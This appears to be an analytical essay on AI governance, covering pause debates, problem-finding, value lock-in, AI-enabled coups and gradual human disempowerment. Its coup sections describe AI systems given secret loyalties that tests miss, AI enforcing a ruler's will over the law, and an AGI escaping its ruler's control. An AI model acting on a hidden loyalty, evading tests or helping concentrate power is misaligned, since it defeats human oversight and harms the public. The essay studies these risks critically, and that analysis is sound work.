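The claim that AI companies can't pause may be a mistake of this kind. Amodei calls a pause infeasible, as many people might have said about giving up CFCs before DuPont changed its mind. The White House and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, so some cooperation is possible. But neither country has to give anything up to set up a hotline, and it is too early to say whether they could agree to slow down. If they could, companies that called a pause infeasible would have helped to prevent one by discouraging governments from trying.

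### Finding problems, and asking AI to settle them

Hin-Yan Liu and Matthijs Maas (2021) argue in *'Solving for X?'* that governments start sorting too soon, because most work on AI governance starts from problems that somebody has already defined. They call for "problem-finding" alongside problem-solving, and distinguish four levels of work. For example, if the subject is fake videos of real people, a court works at the first level, business as usual, when it applies existing defamation law. A legislature works at the second, puzzle-solving, when it requires labels. At the third, researchers look for disruptions, and would ask how courts could work if no jury could trust a recording. At the fourth and highest, they would ask what sort of public life a country should be heading towards over several decades.

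Amsterdam's experience supports their argument. Its engineers set out to remove bias from fraud checks, while many recipients thought the problem was too much paperwork and suspicion. But Liu and Maas's framework is less useful for separating solvable problems from perennial ones. They justify problem-finding by pointing to the "wicked problems" that AI creates, yet researchers who look for overlooked problems often find technical ones. Long before any AI system could deceive its makers, some of these researchers worried about systems that would, and that problem has an end state nearly everyone would welcome. Problem-finding also has no natural end. Liu and Maas accept that problem-solving is also necessary, and a government that already knows its auditors lack independence doesn't need to look for a deeper problem before fixing that one.

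In *Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?* (2026), the political theorist Peter Levine traces the difficulty of wicked problems to a shortage of knowledge, moral disagreement and the question of who has the right to decide. He suggests that a language model might help with the shortage of knowledge by modelling a large part of society. When he asked ChatGPT and Claude whether AI could solve wicked problems, both gave answers implying that it should not, because it has no standing to do so. Levine is not reassured, since their developers chose that behaviour and could change it.

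Levine thinks of AI as a social institution, like a market or a body of law. No single person understands the large models that economists use to estimate the costs of climate change, but people built them and supplied everything in them. On this view, AI could produce answers to value conflicts, as markets and courts already do. Levine suspects AI's rules are worse than those of law or democracy, though he admits to a bias. He fears people will accept its answers anyway because they are instant and cheap, and will lose the value of making decisions for themselves.

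The comparison with institutions helps because it draws attention to the rules. Someone who loses in court can appeal, and someone who loses an election can try again. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer to a policy question has no such procedure unless somebody creates one. Levine offers no evidence for his prediction that people will accept the answers, and Amsterdam's benefit recipients rejected a much more modest system. But those recipients were the people it would judge. Officials who use such a system save time and seldom live with the results, so they may accept its answers more readily.

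### Whether the distinction changes anything

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that sorting the disputes makes little practical difference. Nearly every item on the agenda contains both solvable and perennial questions. However a government classifies them, it should hire good auditors, test halt mechanisms, consult the people affected and review its rules every year. People will also disagree about the sorting. And if AI can replace human AI researchers in 2027, officials will not have time to do it.

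This is largely right about audits and halt mechanisms. It is clear without a theory of perennial problems that a company should not choose its own inspector. It is also right that a rough classification made this month may be more useful than a careful one made in 2028.

But the distinction affects what a government should pay for and whom it should ask. Anthropic's 14-day wait could show how much a waiting period slows research, if the company measures the effect and lets outsiders check. Congress could use that result to choose between a 60-day wait and a cap on computing power, but not to decide what chance of disaster is acceptable. Paying for more forecasts would only postpone that decision. In the case of published weights, sorting the disputes also shows which decisions a later government could reverse.

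If elected politicians do not set a limit on risk, the companies will in effect set one each time they decide to continue training. The companies have promised to hire auditors by December 31, and those auditors will need a limit to audit against, but none of the Accord's five deadlines requires the government to set one.

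## Whether advanced AI could end a recurring conflict by fixing one answer

If a government set a limit on AI risk, people who disliked it could campaign to change it. Most ways of managing a perennial conflict depend on the losing side getting another chance. Californians who want to tax billionaires can try again in 2028, and police departments that cycle between values eventually return to the one they neglected.

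The losing side in a political conflict gets another chance because legislatures can repeal laws, and because rulers die and leave successors who want different things. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of them were slow to carry out their orders, and within hours 190 members entered the chamber and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it attributed the quick vote partly to the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

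Some researchers think advanced AI could remove all of these conditions. The result would be *lock-in*, a state in which one set of values or rulers is so secure that later generations cannot change it.

### Fixing a constitution for good

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that advanced AI could fix one answer to a recurring conflict. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people, could preserve a detailed set of goals, and run institutions that pursue them, for millions of years or longer.

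The philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research organisation that studies the arrival of AGI. He imagines a government that already dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent. It would take four steps:

1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Put that AGI in charge of the country, or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
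3. Store copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that nobody can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that the AIs now in use, which keep learning, still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. A later parliament could vote to repeal the constitution, but the robots would not obey the vote. The ruler's death would also matter less, because medicine might postpone it indefinitely or the ruler could train an AI to imitate him. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself.

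The plan works only if engineers can align an AGI very reliably. Perfect copying preserves the AGI's weights, but the AGI must still apply an old text to situations its writers never imagined, and two faithful readings may differ. If alignment fails, the ruler cannot fix his own answer, though an AI that escaped his control might fix one of its own. If alignment succeeds, the danger is that AI that reliably obeys its operators gives them immense power, as *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out.

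A ruler could build the system in stages. MacAskill describes a world government that secures itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. If each stage carries a 10% risk of losing power, the government has about a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or more than 10,000 years, but it will fall eventually. If it instead halves the risk at every stage, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of never falling. Permanent rule therefore requires a ruler to keep reducing the risk of losing power.

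### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how a small group could get into such a position. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to help, and each of them might refuse or talk. Suppose a plot needs 500 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret less than 1% of the time. If AI replaces all but five of them, the plot stays secret about 95% of the time.

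Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* summarises the three dangers that Davidson and his colleagues identify. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him instead of the law. A developer could give AI systems a secret loyalty that tests miss, wait until the army relies on them, and then use them. A company or agency could keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to plan strategy, hack its opponents or design weapons that nobody else can match.

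For any of these coups to succeed, AI must be good enough to replace the people who could stop a coup by refusing to take part. The army must also adopt the AI before anyone discovers its hidden loyalty or insists on human control, and people outside the plot must be too weak to reverse the coup.

Hadshar doubts that a coup would be necessary. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, she describes a future America that still holds elections. Voters are getting rich and choose whichever candidate offers the nicest benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. She says today's checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and may not work against vast numbers of fast AI workers.

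### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending about 70%. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have to keep some of their subjects content.

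According to this argument, AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, and companies that refuse to use it lose to those that do. Governments face similar pressure from rival countries. As wages fall, states come to depend on taxes on AI profits, so they have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Strikes and protests become less effective because AI can do the strikers' jobs and help the police anticipate unrest. Companies that profit from AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the process.

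Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil and depend little on their citizens. But Norway has been a large oil producer for half a century and has stayed democratic. Similarly, pensioners mostly don't work or fight, but politicians court them because they vote. These examples suggest that votes can protect people who have little economic power. They give less reason to expect this in a country where nearly everyone has little economic power and AI has replaced the officials who count the votes and the soldiers who might defend the election result.

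The obvious remedies can also backfire. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would help people who had lost their jobs. But citizens would depend for their living on a government that no longer needed them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden from the economy to the state. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

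### Ending a conflict without solving it

A conflict of values can end because one side can no longer continue it. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed perhaps 200,000 people, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350, but the Cathars and the Church had not solved their disagreement. The wider conflict over the Church's authority returned with the Protestants, whom Catholic rulers could not wipe out. An AGI that watched for every new heresy might have prevented this return.

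Lock-in can look like a solution that everyone accepts if the ruler chooses what people want. MacAskill expects that most beings after AGI will be AIs, whose makers can choose their preferences, and that parents may be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who controlled these choices would need no secret police, because everyone would sincerely approve of him. *What is lock-in?* describes Toby Ord's distinction between a dystopia that a small group enforces on everyone else and one that people want because they are misguided.

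Agreement of this kind does not solve the conflict, because the ruler has replaced one of the parties to it. It is harder to say why western Europe's religious peace was any better, since it too came partly from later generations caring less about salvation. One difference is that those generations could have changed their minds. English Catholics argued for their rights for more than a century and eventually won them, whereas a population designed to approve of its ruler would never include anyone who argued against him.

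In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, nobody has to fix one answer. People might still disagree about liberty and equality, but it would no longer matter much which side won.

### Whether control could last

Critics object that rivals would stop any one side from settling the conflict for good. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that stories of gradual decline include only the feedback that makes things worse, leave out strikes, political movements and wars, and assume that different countries will follow the same path. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), Hadshar and MacAskill themselves list a much less dramatic possibility, in which competitors soon catch up with the first AGI and governments cope.

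AI's supply chain partly supports both sides. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, Taiwan's TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A few companies dominate each stage, but they differ from stage to stage, are based in more than one country, and depend on one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power does not by itself show that people will lose control permanently. An argument for permanent loss must also explain why the usual means of correction would fail.

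Kulveit and colleagues' explanation is that people lose their bargaining power as AI replaces them. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest in the early years, while workers can still strike and soldiers can still disobey. The outcome depends largely on whether people object before they lose that power.

MacAskill argues that rivalry between countries need not keep questions open within them. If future weapons make defence much easier than attack, each government could lock in its own answer at home and leave the others alone. Rivalry would preserve some variety between countries, but it would not help a dissident who could not leave.

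Another objection is that nobody can predict anything over such periods. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that no one knows what the world will look like after AGI, so nobody should be confident about how today's actions will affect it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) also treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome.

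MacAskill replies that a roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. Past regimes fell for particular reasons, such as a ruler's death or a new invention, and technology might remove those reasons. This shows that history is a poor guide, but it doesn't show that history will settle into one lasting regime. The claim that a regime could last millions of years rests entirely on reasoning about machines that nobody has built. The case for precautions doesn't need that claim, because a regime that lasted two hundred years would be bad enough for everyone who lived under it to justify them.

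### Rules that protect other rules

Some entrenchment is desirable. Finnveden and colleagues use "lock-in" for any moment after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, a definition that would include the eradication of smallpox. Many constitutions also make rights hard to repeal. After Hitler used a vote of parliament to take over its lawmaking power, West Germany's 1949 constitution barred any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity.

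Fixing one answer permanently can also protect an injustice. In March 1861 the US Congress proposed an amendment that would have permanently barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war. Too few states ratified it, and the amendment that abolished slavery took effect in December 1865. If an AGI had enforced the 1861 proposal, the 1865 amendment would have been impossible.

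A country that wants to prevent lock-in therefore has to make at least one rule durable, the rule against locking in the others. This is consistent because a rule about how people can change laws differs from a rule about what the laws must be. But rules about changing laws can also favor one side. If two-thirds of legislators must approve any change, whoever likes the present law has an advantage. It is reasonable to make grants of power temporary and protections against power durable, because someone mistakenly given power may be able to block any correction, while people usually remain free to argue against a mistaken protection. People will still disagree about which laws belong in which group. A right to own powerful AI, for example, might be a grant of power or a protection against it.

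A second difficulty is that preventing the misuse of AI may require somebody powerful. If ten AI projects each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one will is about 18%. A single project would cut this to 2%, but it would give its owners the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues fear. MacAskill admits in his other essay for Forethought that plans for a single leader or project carry this risk. He prefers a leading country that divides power among several companies, a coalition of democracies, or a project that includes the whole world.

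Better design could ease this conflict. For example, it might let inspectors check how a company uses its computers without letting them use those computers. But somebody must still decide how much risk of disaster to accept to avoid a dangerous concentration of power.

### Expiry dates, divided authority and delay

MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. They could also lapse after a certain amount of computation, since AI might fit a century of change into a few years. Thomas Jefferson proposed something similar in a 1789 letter to Madison, arguing that "the earth belongs always to the living generation". He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that the law should expire then. Madison replied that a government that kept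 expiring would be too weak, and that people would fight over property whenever the laws protecting it ran out.

The best evidence for MacAskill's proposal comes from Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964 and started to renegotiate them in 1969, and permanent agreements took effect in 1973. The interim terms helped persuade other countries to join a project that the United States dominated, and the permanent ones reduced America's share of the votes. But no member could have used the satellites to stop the others from renegotiating.

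Expiry dates have worked less well for powers that governments want to keep. In 2001 the Patriot Act gave American investigators new surveillance powers, and Congress set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date gives legislators another vote but doesn't ensure that they use it well. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a stronger version for AI systems that governments adopt in an emergency. The system itself would shut down on the expiry date, and an independent board could withdraw permission sooner. This might work if a government that wants to keep the system can't remove the timer.

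Dividing authority is meant to keep refusal possible. Proposals include buying military AI from several suppliers, giving several branches of government the power to inspect it, and training models to obey the law and reject requests to help with a coup. Divided authority worked well in South Korea, where legislators, soldiers and judges each helped to stop Yoon. But they were people, and models from three suppliers might all fail in the same way. Researchers have begun to test whether models refuse such requests. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether that depends on who is asking or in what language. Someone still has to decide which requests a model should refuse, because some people who want to shift power, such as union organisers, have legitimate aims.

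Delay is most useful before steps that nobody can undo. MacAskill wants countries to postpone large claims to resources in space, because the sun gives off more than a billion times the energy that reaches Earth, and whoever captured much of it first might never lose the lead. The critic of his essays replies that advanced AI might help people write better space treaties later, so signing one now could be a mistake. This is a good reason to make an early treaty temporary, but not to let the first arrivals claim whatever they want.

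The nearest precedent is Antarctica. A 1959 treaty froze all territorial claims there, and a 1991 protocol banned mining but lets members call for a review from 2048 onward. Both have held so far, but mining under the Antarctic ice would be very expensive, so nobody has had much reason to break the ban.
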